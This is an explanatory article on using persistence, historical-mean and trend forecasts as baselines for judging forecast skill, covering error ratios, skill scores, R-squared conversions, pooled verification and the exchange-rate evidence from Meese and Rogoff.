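# Persistence as a baseline for forecast skill: error ratios, R-squared gains, and the choice between trend and mean reversion

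## The simple forecasts that serve as baselines

A persistence forecast is the prediction that a quantity will stay at its last observed value. It is also called a no-change, naive or random-walk forecast. It takes no skill to make, so meteorologists, economists, sea-ice researchers and sales planners use it as a baseline for judging forecasts that do take skill. Two other baselines are just as simple. The historical-mean forecast, which meteorologists call climatology, is that the future value will equal the long-run average. The trend forecast is that the quantity will keep changing at its past rate.

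Forecasters need a baseline because the size of an error doesn't by itself show whether a forecast is good. A forecast that typically misses by 2 points is very good if the index often jumps by 10 between readings, but if the index seldom moves by more than half a point, repeating the last reading would be more accurate. Errors are even harder to judge when the quantity is unfamiliar. *A Sequence-to-Sequence ConvLSTM Approach for Leaf Area Index Forecasting* (2026) reports errors of 0.30 to 0.36 in forecasting an index of how densely leaves cover the ground, up to 30 days ahead. Few readers could say whether 0.36 is a large error. It is more useful to know that the errors are 35% smaller than those of a persistence forecast, as the paper also reports.

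Comparing a forecast with a baseline also helps account for changes in how hard the task is. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compares the error of six-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with that of persistence. The forecast error had reached its lowest value yet in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere the error of persistence had also fallen, so the weather had probably become a little easier to forecast. In the northern hemisphere the error of persistence had risen, which makes the improvement there more impressive. *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by meteorologists, defines "skill" as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference such as persistence. Many forecasts in practical use have no skill by this definition. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on forecasting demand, cites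 Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than a forecast of no change.

### Horizon, error and out-of-sample tests

A forecast's origin is the last period for which the forecaster has data, and its horizon (h) is the number of periods from the origin to the target date. With data up to March, a forecast of the June value of a monthly index has a horizon of three. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that forecasts of one series at 1 step and at 400 steps can have very little in common. The latest few values may dominate at one step but be irrelevant at 400, where trend and season matter most.

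The error is the forecast minus the observed value. Forecasters usually summarize many errors with the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the units of the index. *Forecast verification* works through a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts. Their squared errors add up to 100, so the MSE is 10 and the RMSE is 3.2 °C. Squaring gives large errors a heavy weight. The forecast for the first day was 6 degrees too warm, which accounts for 36 of the 100.

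Whether an error of 3.2 °C is good depends on how well simple forecasts do on the same sample. The previous day's temperature is available for nine of the ten days. Using it as the forecast on those nine days gives an RMSE of 5.3 °C, compared with 2.7 °C for the actual forecasts. A constant forecast of 14 °C, which the site uses as the long-run average in one of its calculations, gives 5.6 °C. The actual forecasts therefore had roughly half the error of either baseline, though nine days are far too few to conclude much.

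Such comparisons are fair only out-of-sample, on data that nobody used to build or tune the forecast. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of course notes from Duke University, explains that a model fitted to past data draws on values from both before and after each date, and that it can fit noise along with the signal. In the notes' example, a model fits the first 80 values of a series with an MSE of 0.89 and forecasts the remaining 20 with an MSE of 1.02. The gap is modest, presumably because the model is too simple to overfit much. The notes also warn that an analyst who tries many models on the held-out data and keeps the best one may have overfitted those data as well.

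A single origin gives only one forecast for each horizon, so most serious tests use a rolling origin. The analyst makes a forecast, moves the origin forward one period, and repeats this until the end of the data.

### Calculating the three forecasts

The persistence forecast is the last observed value, y(t), at every horizon. On a chart, it is a flat line from the last point. The historical-mean forecast is also a flat line, at the average of the values up to the forecast origin.

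The trend forecast has two forms, which people often confuse. One adds h times the estimated change per period to the last value. The other fits a line through the past values and extends it to the forecast date, even if the last value lies off the line. Bushuk, Ali and colleagues (2024) use a fitted line as one of their references in *Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice*. For each year, they fit the line to every September from 1979 through the year before and extend it by one year.

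The period used to estimate the rate also matters, because a 40-year trend and a 3-day trend can point in opposite directions. For sea ice a few days ahead, *Data-Driven Short-Term Daily Operational Sea Ice Regional Forecasting* (2022) tested persistence, the historical average for the date, and averages, straight lines and curves fitted to the latest days. Only persistence and a straight line fitted to three days could compete with the neural network being studied.

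Series with a seasonal cycle need an adjustment. In January, plain persistence implies that July will be just as cold, and a forecast that beats it has shown only that its maker owns a calendar. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that papers at leading machine-learning venues still set non-seasonal benchmarks for long-range forecasts of seasonal series. There are two common repairs for persistence:

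- **Last year's value for the same month.** The forecast for next April is last April's figure. *Low-hanging fruit* calls this the seasonal naive forecast.
- **Persistence of the anomaly.** An anomaly is the deviation from the seasonal norm. The forecaster subtracts the norm for the current month, carries the remainder forward, and adds the norm for the target month.

If an index normally stands at 40 in January and 60 in April, a reading of 43 this January is 3 above the norm, and persistence of the anomaly gives a forecast of 63 for April. The seasonal naive forecast is last April's figure, say 58. The two can differ a good deal because the first uses the latest reading and the second uses one from nine months ago. Climate researchers mostly carry the anomaly forward. *SciExam for ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests whether models of El Niño can beat a forecast that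 holds the current anomaly fixed for one to twelve months ahead.

The norm takes some care to estimate. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), on weather several weeks ahead, uses an average for each calendar day, smoothed over seven days. Its baseline also shrinks the anomaly before carrying it forward, so the forecast is a blend of persistence and the historical mean. The historical-mean forecast also has a seasonal version, which is simpler because it just uses the average for the same month, week or day in earlier years.

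### Which series suits which forecast

How well the last value predicts a later one depends on the autocorrelation at horizon h, written ρ_h, which is the correlation between values of the index h periods apart. A high reading now usually means a high reading h periods later if ρ_h is close to 1, but the current reading is little help if ρ_h is near 0.

Some series return to a fixed mean. The effect of a shock on the index wears off, and ρ_h falls towards zero as the horizon grows. In the extreme case, nothing carries over from one period to the next, and the index scatters around its mean. The historical mean is then the best forecast available, as *Low-hanging fruit* notes, and persistence does badly because it projects each temporary deviation into the future.

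A random walk has no level to return to. Each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable step, like the running score of someone who gains a point for heads and loses one for tails. Even after a run of heads, the best forecast of the score after one more toss, or a hundred more, is the current score. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no method can predict a true random walk better than persistence, and any method that beats it in a test does so by chance. Persistence is still not accurate in absolute terms. The variance of its error grows in proportion to the horizon, so its RMSE grows with the square root of the horizon and is twice as large at four periods as at one.

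Other series keep returning to a sloping trend line. If the slope is stable, the fitted line gives good forecasts even far ahead, and their error hardly grows with the horizon. *Simple forecasting models* cautions that this assumption is often inappropriate and that the resulting margins of error are usually too narrow.

These series can look alike on a chart. A random walk without drift may climb for years by chance. A random walk with upward drift, whose steps have a positive mean, does tend to climb, but after a bad year it continues from the lower level, whereas a series with a fixed trend would return to its old line. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes the historical mean and the random walk as two extremes with a spectrum of possibilities between them, and many real indices probably fall between the two.

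### A worked example

Take an invented index whose average over a long earlier record is 50. Its next ten values are

50, 52, 54, 58, 60, 59, 56, 54, 53, 51.

The test covers the last four values (56, 54, 53 and 51), each forecast from one period before and again from four periods before. The historical-mean forecast is always 50. The trend forecast starts at the last value and adds the average change per period since the first of the ten values. At period 6, the index stands at 59 and has risen by 9 points in five periods, or 1.8 per period. For period 7, persistence gives 59, the historical mean gives 50 and the trend gives 60.8, while the actual value is 56. At period 3, the index stands at 54 after rising an average of 2 points per period, so the trend forecast for period 7 is 54 + 4 × 2 = 62.

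| Forecast | Errors, h = 1 | RMSE, h = 1 | Errors, h = 4 | RMSE, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 2.1 | −2, 4, 7, 8 | 5.8 |
| Historical mean | −6, −4, −3, −1 | 3.9 | −6, −4, −3, −1 | 3.9 |
| Trend | 4.8, 3.0, 1.6, 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.0, 14.7, 17.0, 15.2 | 13.9 |

Persistence is the most accurate forecast one period ahead, and the historical mean is the least accurate. Four periods ahead, the historical mean is the most accurate by a wide margin. Its forecasts and errors are the same at both horizons, but persistence and the trend forecast are less accurate at the longer one. The trend forecast is very inaccurate there because it extends the early rise past the peak.

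An RMSE of 2 points barely matches persistence at a horizon of one period, but at four periods it would be about a third of persistence's error and half of the historical mean's.

This ranking is specific to this index. If a steady rise of 5 points per period were added to the same ten values, so that they ran from 50 to 96, the trend forecast's errors would not change, because the estimated rate would include the added rise. Persistence and the trend forecast would then have almost equal errors one period ahead (3.1 and 3.2), and the trend forecast would have the smaller error four periods ahead (13.9, against 16.2 for persistence). The historical mean, still at 50, would be off by about 41 points at both horizons.

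The same kind of reversal occurs in real data. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) compares baselines for air temperature two metres above the ground. Persistence has an RMSE of 3.00 K at three days and 3.27 K at five. The average for the week of the year has an RMSE of 3.19 K at both lead times, so it is less accurate than persistence at three days but more accurate at five.

The margins can be far larger when the horizon is very short or very long. For one-day-ahead forecasts in a test on the Bay of Bengal, *Too Rare to Learn* (2026) reports an error of 0.0242 for persistence and 0.0929 for the historical mean, in standardised units. *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (Kim, Jang and Jo, 2026) estimates nitrogen in Korean coastal waters between quarterly surveys. When the last survey was 105 to 135 days old, the historical mean had an average absolute error 33% below that of persistence.

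For a series that returns to its mean, the RMSE of persistence has an upper limit, which *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) puts at √2, or about 1.4, times the RMSE of the historical mean. At long horizons, the last value and the future value are unrelated departures from the average. The squared error of persistence includes both departures, so on average it is twice that of the historical mean, which includes only the future one.

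A forecaster can therefore look more skillful by choosing persistence as the baseline at a long horizon or the historical mean at a short one. Allan Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992) reports general agreement that the baseline should instead be whichever naive forecast is most accurate. Murphy also found that the results on when each one is more accurate had had little effect on practice, though they were by then more than 30 years old. The rule is hard to apply to a new index with a short record, because nobody knows in advance which naive forecast will be most accurate. Forecasters still disagree about which of these forecasts is the fair standard, and at what horizon.

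## How error ratios, skill scores and R-squared gains are calculated and read

Once a forecaster has chosen a baseline, several formulas can express how far the forecast beats it, and they give different numbers for the same errors. The most direct is the RMSE ratio:

RMSE ratio = RMSE of the forecast ÷ RMSE of the baseline

A ratio below 1 means that the forecast is more accurate than the baseline. Many researchers subtract the ratio from 1, so that higher numbers are better, and call the result a skill score. Others square the ratio first, which amounts to comparing mean squared errors:

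Skill score based on RMSE = 1 − ratio

Skill score based on squared error = 1 − ratio²

With persistence as the baseline, the skill score based on squared error is the R-squared gain over persistence, which is the share of persistence's squared error that the forecast removes. A forecast with an RMSE ratio of 0.90 reduces RMSE by 10% and squared error by 19%, since 0.90² is 0.81.

| RMSE ratio | Gain on RMSE | Gain on squared error |
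|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.10 | −10% | −21% |
| 2.00 | −100% | −300% |

For small gains, the figure for squared error is almost exactly double the figure for RMSE.

Fields differ in whether they calculate skill from RMSE or from squared error. *Transferable Dual-Stream Representations for Mesoscale-Preserving Sea Surface Temperature Downscaling* (Doshi, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) uses RMSE to score its estimates of fine-scale sea temperatures and reports up to 85.6% skill relative to persistence. On squared error, the same result would be about 98%. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) asks centres that issue seasonal forecasts to use squared error, with climatology as the baseline. WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* also gives the conversion to the RMSE version,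 1 − √(1 − S), where S is the score on squared error, so a score of 0.36 becomes 0.20.

*Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also uses squared error, for wind speeds several weeks ahead. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) starts from the ratio of squared errors, for which lower is better. Financial economists call the squared-error score an out-of-sample R-squared, and *Forecast verification* lists it as the "reduction of variance". Before comparing 20% improvements from two papers, a reader needs to know whether each paper squared the errors and which baseline it used.

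Skill scores based on RMSE and on squared error can differ widely. In the ten-day temperature sample, the forecasts' error was lower than persistence's by 49% on RMSE and 74% on squared error.

All of these scores have a maximum of 1, for a perfect forecast, but no minimum. In the invented ten-value index, the historical mean has a gain over persistence of 53% on squared error four periods ahead. One period ahead, its gain is −244%, because its squared error is 3.4 times that of persistence.

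### Theil's U and the mean absolute scaled error

Economists call the RMSE ratio against a no-change forecast Theil's U. The econometrician Henri Theil also proposed another coefficient with the same name, which divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean squares of the forecasts and the outcomes. This second coefficient always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't compare the forecast with persistence. For an index near 5,000, a forecast with an RMSE of 54 scores about 0.005, which looks very good even if the forecast is worse than persistence.

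The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) uses absolute errors, so large misses count for less than they do in the RMSE. It divides the forecast's mean absolute error on the test data by the mean absolute error of one-step persistence forecasts on the training data. The denominator doesn't grow with the forecast horizon, so long-range forecasts often have a MASE above 1 even when they beat persistence at their own horizon.

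In the invented index, for example, the first six values changed by an average of 2.2 points per period. Four periods ahead, persistence has a mean absolute error of 5.25 points and so a MASE of 2.4, while the historical mean has an error of 3.5 points and a MASE of 1.6. Both MASEs are above 1, though the historical mean's error is a third smaller than persistence's.

### Level R-squared and the gain over persistence

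"R-squared" on its own is ambiguous. Level R-squared is the share of the variance of the index itself that a forecast explains:

Level R-squared = 1 − MSE of the forecast ÷ variance of the index

Out-of-sample R-squared is also a skill score, with the average of the test values as its baseline. Hydrologists use it to judge forecasts of river flow and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) and *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) both present it as the special case of a skill score that uses squared error and the mean as the baseline. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that it can be negative, unlike the R-squared of an ordinary regression on the data used to fit it.

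The average is a weak rival if an index moves slowly. Suppose the index has a stable mean and a stable variance, σ². The variance of the difference between two values h periods apart is σ² + σ² − 2ρ_hσ², which is 2σ²(1 − ρ_h). That difference is the error of a persistence forecast. Dividing by σ² and subtracting from 1 gives

Level R-squared of persistence = 2ρ_h − 1

With an autocorrelation of 0.98, persistence has a level R-squared of 0.96, and all the forecaster has done is copy the last value.

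A forecast with a level R-squared of R² has a mean squared error of σ²(1 − R²). Dividing this by the squared error of persistence gives the conversion between the two measures:

Gain over persistence = 1 − (1 − R²) ÷ (2(1 − ρ_h))

At ρ_h = 0.98 the denominator is 0.04. A model with a level R-squared of 0.97 leaves 0.03 of the variance unexplained, so its squared error is 25% smaller than persistence's. A model with a level R-squared of 0.95 leaves 0.05 unexplained, so its squared error is 25% larger than persistence's, even though most readers would consider both R-squared values excellent.

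The conversion also shows what an extra 0.01 of level R-squared is worth:

| ρ_h | Level R-squared of persistence | Gain over persistence if level R-squared is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50% |

A reported R-squared increase of 0.01 may be large or tiny, depending on which R-squared is meant. It is a large gain if the level R-squared of a slow-moving index rose from 0.96 to 0.97, but a tiny one if the gain over persistence rose from 0.00 to 0.01, because the forecast has then removed only 1% of persistence's squared error.

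Some papers report the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes as R-squared. It equals the level R-squared defined above only if the forecasts have no bias and the right amplitude. Otherwise the squared correlation is higher, and the conversion overstates the gain.

Rounding can also distort the estimated gain over persistence. An autocorrelation reported as 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985. For a model with a level R-squared of 0.97, the gain would be 40% at the lower end and zero at the upper end. Calculating the gain from the mean squared errors of the model and persistence over the same dates is much better than reconstructing it from published correlations.

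Level R-squared is at least as misleading for a series without a stable mean, such as a stock index, although the formula for persistence doesn't hold there. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the closing level of the S&P 500 one day ahead over 966 trading days from 2021 to 2025. The inputs included volatility, interest rates, unemployment, consumer sentiment and several technical indicators. They trained five linear regressions and 24 configurations of two kinds of neural network, repeating the training 30 times for each neural network configuration.

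Persistence had an RMSE of 53.16 index points, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.9973 with the outcomes. The best single-layer LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, had an RMSE of 54.06 and a correlation of 0.9972. The square of that correlation is above 0.99, which would look excellent in most contexts, but the network's gain over persistence was −3.4%, meaning its mean squared error was 3.4% higher. The most accurate network had an average RMSE of 53.97, so it was also less accurate than persistence, as were all five regressions.

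As Sitaula and Opitz observe, any model that predicts a value close to the previous one will have a correlation near 1 on such data. The correlation mostly reflects how much the index moved during the test. Persistence's figures imply that the index had a standard deviation of about 720 points, which is large because prices rose so much over the four years. With the same daily errors but a standard deviation of 100 points, the R-squared for index levels would have been about 0.72.

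A chart of one-step persistence forecasts creates the same illusion, because the forecast line is the actual series shifted by one period and seems to follow the outcomes closely. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, whereas the forecast error is the vertical distance.

### Pooling countries or sites

Level R-squared can also be high because the data come from places with different averages. Suppose an index averages 30 in one country and 70 in another, and varies unpredictably around each average with a standard deviation of 5. A forecaster who always predicts 30 for the first country and 70 for the second anticipates none of the movements. The level R-squared is zero within each country but 0.94 when the two are pooled into one test. The forecasts have a mean squared error of 25 in both cases, but pooling changes the baseline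 from each country's own average to the common average of 50, which is 20 points from either country's average and has a mean squared error of 425.

*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) uses simulated weather on two islands to show that pooling places with different climates can inflate skill scores. Each day's temperature was drawn at random from a bell curve, centred above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The forecasts were also random draws from the local curve, unrelated to the actual weather, and the event to predict was a temperature above zero. When the islands were pooled, three standard scores for yes/no events all showed positive skill, which increased as the two averages were set further apart. The usual calculation assumes that the event has the same probability everywhere, in this case 50%, so forecasts score higher just for reflecting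 that one island is warmer.

The inflation can be considerable in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at locations across the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, the share of forecast or observed events that the forecaster got right, adjusted for hits expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 with all locations pooled, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six classes by how often such rain falls and averaged the classes' scores. This score is for yes/no events, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to R-squared, but the mechanism is the same as in the two-country example.

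Using persistence as the baseline removes this problem, because the last value already reflects each country's usual level. In the two-country example, persistence has a mean squared error of 50 in each country and 50 in the pooled data. The constant forecasts therefore improve on persistence by 50% however the analyst groups the data. The improvement is real, because persistence is a bad forecast for an index that scatters around a fixed mean.

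A pooled skill score can still represent the typical country poorly. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, show that a pooled score is a weighted sum of the scores for each subset of the data. Each subset's weight is its share of the cases multiplied by the ratio of the baseline's error in that subset to its error overall. Countries where the baseline has larger errors therefore get more weight. With persistence as the baseline, those are the countries where the index is most volatile.

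In one invented example, a forecast covers two 30-year periods. The baseline's mean error score is 0.26 in the quiet period and 2.70 in the volatile one. The forecast has a skill of 0.15 in the quiet period, 0.08 in the volatile period and 0.09 overall. Halving the forecast's error in the quiet period raises the skill there to 0.58 but the overall skill only to 0.13. Halving the error in the volatile period instead raises the overall skill to 0.51.

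The weights add up to 1, so if the baseline forecasts are the same in both calculations, the pooled score must lie between the lowest and highest separate scores. A pooled score above all the separate ones means the baseline has changed, as it did when the common average of 50 replaced the two national averages.

To avoid the problem, Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and, if a single figure is needed, taking a weighted average. They also advise checking that forecasts of the local climatology have zero skill before scoring anything else. For R-squared, subtracting each country's own average before pooling gives much the same protection.

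Skill scores have no lower limit, so one very bad score can dominate an average. For the invented ten-value index, the historical mean's gains over persistence are −244% at one period and 53% at four periods, which average −96%. If the analyst instead adds up the squared errors at both horizons and calculates a single gain from the totals, the result is 18%. I would not trust either summary without seeing the separate scores.

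### Correlation, amplitude and bias

A forecast can be closely correlated with the outcomes and still lose to a baseline. Allan Murphy worked out why in 1988, by splitting the squared-error skill score into three parts. Gómez, Barboza and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models*, give the formula for a baseline equal to the average of the observations:

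Skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((f̄ − ō)/s_o)²

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and observations, s_f and s_o are their standard deviations, and f̄ and ō are their averages. The squared correlation is the highest skill the forecast could have. The middle term is the penalty for conditional bias, which arises when the forecasts vary too much or too little. The last term is the penalty for overall bias, which arises when the forecasts are too high or too low on average.

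In the ten-day temperature sample in *Forecast verification*, the correlation between forecasts and observations is 0.914, so the squared correlation is 0.836. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 5.5 °C, against 7.1 °C for the observations, which lowers the skill score by 0.020. They are also 0.8 °C too warm on average, which lowers it by another 0.013. The skill score is therefore 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013 = 0.803. Both penalties are small because the forecasts are good.

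Bias can greatly reduce a forecast's skill. An unbiased forecast with a correlation of 0.9 and the ideal amplitude has a skill of 0.81. If the same forecast runs one standard deviation too high, its skill falls to 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, and the plain average would have been more accurate.

The middle term, conditional bias, is zero when the standard deviation of the forecasts is r times that of the observations, so a forecaster with imperfect information should predict smaller swings than actually occur. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the forecasts vary as much as the observations. When the forecast is 10 points above average, the outcome will on average be only 6 points above. If the forecasts varied twice as much as the observations, with the same correlation, their skill would be 0.36 − 1.96 = −1.60.

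If the forecasts vary as much as the observations and have no overall bias, the formula reduces to 2r − 1. WMO therefore warns that such forecasts beat climatology only if the correlation exceeds about 0.5. Persistence forecasts meet both conditions because they are past values of the index itself. Their correlation with the outcomes is ρ_h, which again gives a level R-squared of 2ρ_h − 1.

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, treat the squared correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill. A forecaster can often achieve much of that potential by subtracting the average bias and shrinking the forecasts toward their mean, if past errors are a fair guide to future ones.

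Gómez and colleagues tested this score on simulated data and found that models with too little variability ranked highest unless the correlation was high. They consider this a defect because a climate model should reproduce the real range of the climate. The ranking is correct, however, if the goal is to minimise squared error.

Murphy's formula can also explain a gain over persistence if the analyst applies it to changes instead of levels. Persistence forecasts zero change, so as long as the average change over the test is close to zero, the gain follows from the same three terms, with r now the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. Suppose that correlation is 0.2 and there is no overall bias. If the standard deviation of the predicted changes is a fifth of that of the actual changes, the gain is 4%. If it is half, the gain is 0.04 − 0.09, or −5%, and if the two are equal,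 the gain is −60%. A model with some real information about the next change can therefore do much worse than persistence because the changes it predicts are too large.

### From correct directions to an R-squared gain

Forecasters of prices often report how often they predicted the direction of the change correctly. Being right 55% or 60% of the time sounds respectable, but the same forecasts frequently have a gain over persistence near zero or below it. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, argues that this is what one should expect, and derives a formula that connects the two measures:

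Gain over persistence = κ(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of correct directions, and κ is a number that depends on how much the sizes of the changes vary.

In a simple example, every change is 10 points, up or down. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time and expects a rise should predict the average outcome, which is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 point. The error is 9 points when the direction is right and 11 points when it is wrong. The mean squared error is 99, compared with 100 for persistence, so the gain is 1%. This equals (2 × 0.55 − 1)², and κ is 1.

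Real changes vary in size, and nobody can fully foresee the size of the next one. This lowers κ. It would be about 0.64 if the changes, measured against their predictable volatility, followed a normal distribution. Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns of the S&P 500 and 0.48 for those of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, where extreme days are more common than under a normal distribution. With κ at 0.55, the formula gives:

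| Correct directions | Gain over persistence | RMSE ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.0009 | 0.9996 |
| 55% | 0.0055 | 0.997 |
| 60% | 0.022 | 0.989 |
| 70% | 0.088 | 0.955 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A forecaster who always got the direction right would still have 45% of persistence's squared error. Readers can also use the formula in reverse to check claims that seem too good. A 25% gain over persistence on daily S&P 500 returns would mean getting the direction right about 84% of the time, far above the 55% to 60% that Zhang cites as typical in financial forecasting.

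The result rests on several assumptions. The baseline is persistence, meaning a random walk without drift. The chance of getting the direction right is the same in every period, whatever the size of the change. The size of a change is a predictable level of volatility multiplied by a random factor whose average size is constant. The forecaster scales each prediction to minimise the squared error. Under these assumptions, the formula gives the expected gain in a very long test.

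The expected gain depends heavily on the size of the predicted changes. A forecaster who gets 55% of directions right but always predicts a change of the full average size rather than a tenth of it has an expected gain of κ(2(2p − 1) − 1), or −44%, under the same assumptions. With predicted changes of that size, the gain is positive only if more than 75% of the directions are right.

Zhang tested the formula on the last 20% of long histories of both stock indices. The direction forecasts were simulated, with 100 sets at each of 20 accuracy levels from 50% to 100%. The well-scaled forecasts followed the predicted curve, though some with modest accuracy had negative gains because their correct calls happened to fall in calm periods. Forecasts of full average size often had negative gains despite being right more than half the time. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they can't show that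 real forecasters meet its assumptions.

The assumption most likely to fail is probably that accuracy is unrelated to the size of the change. In one set of simulations, Zhang made the predicted changes three times as large when the direction was right as when it was wrong, and the gains rose far above the curve. No real forecaster could know in advance which directions were right, but one who is right more often about large changes, and predicts larger changes at those times, could also achieve larger gains than the formula gives. A forecaster who is right mostly on days with small changes would achieve smaller gains, and could do worse than persistence even with 55% of the directions correct.

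## The case for no change as the standard to beat

The case for persistence is strongest for series that behave much like a random walk, as market prices often do. If traders were confident that a price would be higher next month, they would buy now, and most of the rise would happen right away. The remaining movements are largely unpredictable, so a model can do little better than forecast the last price.

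Persistence also has no parameters, so nobody can estimate them badly. Consider a forecaster who suspects that a random walk has drift. Its steps have a variance of σ² and a true mean of μ, and the forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last n steps. The expected squared errors h periods ahead are

Persistence: hσ² + h²μ²

Random walk with estimated drift: hσ² + h²σ²/n

Adding an estimated drift helps only if μ² is greater than σ²/n, that is, if the true drift is larger than the standard error of its estimate. If there is no drift and the forecaster has 44 months of data, the estimate raises the expected squared error twelve months ahead by 12/44, or 27%. Each further coefficient usually adds more estimation error, so a model can be closer to the truth than persistence and still forecast less accurately.

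Persistence also leaves little room for adjustment after the results are known. An analyst can change a regression's inputs, lags and training period until it does well on the test data, but anyone who uses the same series and the same definition of the last value gets the same persistence forecast. How the last value is defined matters a great deal for oil prices.

### Exchange rates

The best-known evidence for persistence comes from Meese and Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the British pound, the Japanese yen and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. They mainly tested three economic models, which explain exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. The first model assumes that prices adjust at once, the second assumes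 that they adjust slowly, and the third adds trade balances to the second. They also tested the forward rate, a random walk with drift, several models that use only past exchange rates, and a vector autoregression, which forecasts each variable from past values of all of them.

The data began in March 1973, at the start of the floating-rate period. Meese and Rogoff made their first forecasts from November 1976, for one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They repeated the forecasts every month until June 1981, re-estimating every model each time. For the three economic models, they calculated the forecasts from the actual future values of money, income and the other inputs. This gave the models a large advantage over any real forecaster, who would have to predict those values too.

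Even so, none of the representative economic or time-series models had a lower RMSE than persistence at any horizon. The size of the shortfall is clearest in a variant that replaces money supplies with national price levels, which Meese and Rogoff tried because the usual relationship between money and prices was breaking down:

| Exchange rate | Horizon | RMSE of persistence | RMSE ratios of the three models |
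|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 month | 3.2% | 1.04 to 1.19 |
| Dollar/mark | 12 months | 13.0% | 1.17 to 1.35 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 month | 3.7% | 1.00 to 1.19 |
| Dollar/yen | 12 months | 18.3% | 1.12 to 1.19 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 month | 2.6% | 1.00 to 1.15 |
| Dollar/pound | 12 months | 10.0% | 1.23 to 1.48 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 month | 2.0% | 1.10 to 1.25 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 12 months | 8.7% | 1.09 to 1.21 |

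Persistence won without being accurate. A typical miss of 18% on the yen after a year would be of little comfort to an importer.

A few variants did beat persistence. One of the slow-adjustment models forecast the yen/mark rate twelve months ahead with an RMSE of 16.0%, against 19.4% for persistence, a 32% reduction in squared error. The same model failed to beat persistence for the pound/yen and pound/mark rates. Meese and Rogoff tried so many combinations of model, currency and horizon that a few successes would be likely even if none of the models had skill. The test period also contains fewer than five separate twelve-month periods, so results at that horizon are much less certain than at one month.

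Meese and Rogoff expected one of the estimated time-series models to beat the random walk in a large enough sample, and they did not conclude that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly. They noted that a restriction that is only roughly correct can still improve forecasts by reducing estimation error. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they checked whether bad estimates explained the economic models' failure by taking a wide range of coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. No combination beat persistence at horizons under twelve months, though some did at longer ones. Estimation error was therefore probably not the main problem, at least for the economic models.

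Four decades of further research have produced a mixed record. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 reported forecast errors from nearly 50 studies, each expressed as an RMSE ratio to a random walk. The mean ratio was 1.042, so the average forecast had an RMSE about 4% higher than persistence's. The standard deviation was 0.231, which leaves room for many ratios below 1 and for some very bad ones. Jackson and Magkonis then estimated how the ratio varied with the features of each forecast:

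| Feature of the forecast | Approximate effect on the RMSE ratio |
|---|---|
| Purchasing-power-parity model instead of a monetary model | −7% |
| Real-interest-rate model instead of a monetary model | +9% |
| Nonlinear instead of linear method | +5% |
| Data from several countries estimated together | −3% |
| Daily or weekly instead of monthly data | −9% |
| Each additional year of horizon | −2% |

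Purchasing power parity is the idea that exchange rates tend to move towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries. It implies a slow return to a mean, which would also explain the improvement at longer horizons. A ratio 7% below the overall average would be about 0.97, a small gain over persistence of roughly 5% on squared error. A later model that simply assumes a half-life for the return to parity has provided stronger evidence for this approach.

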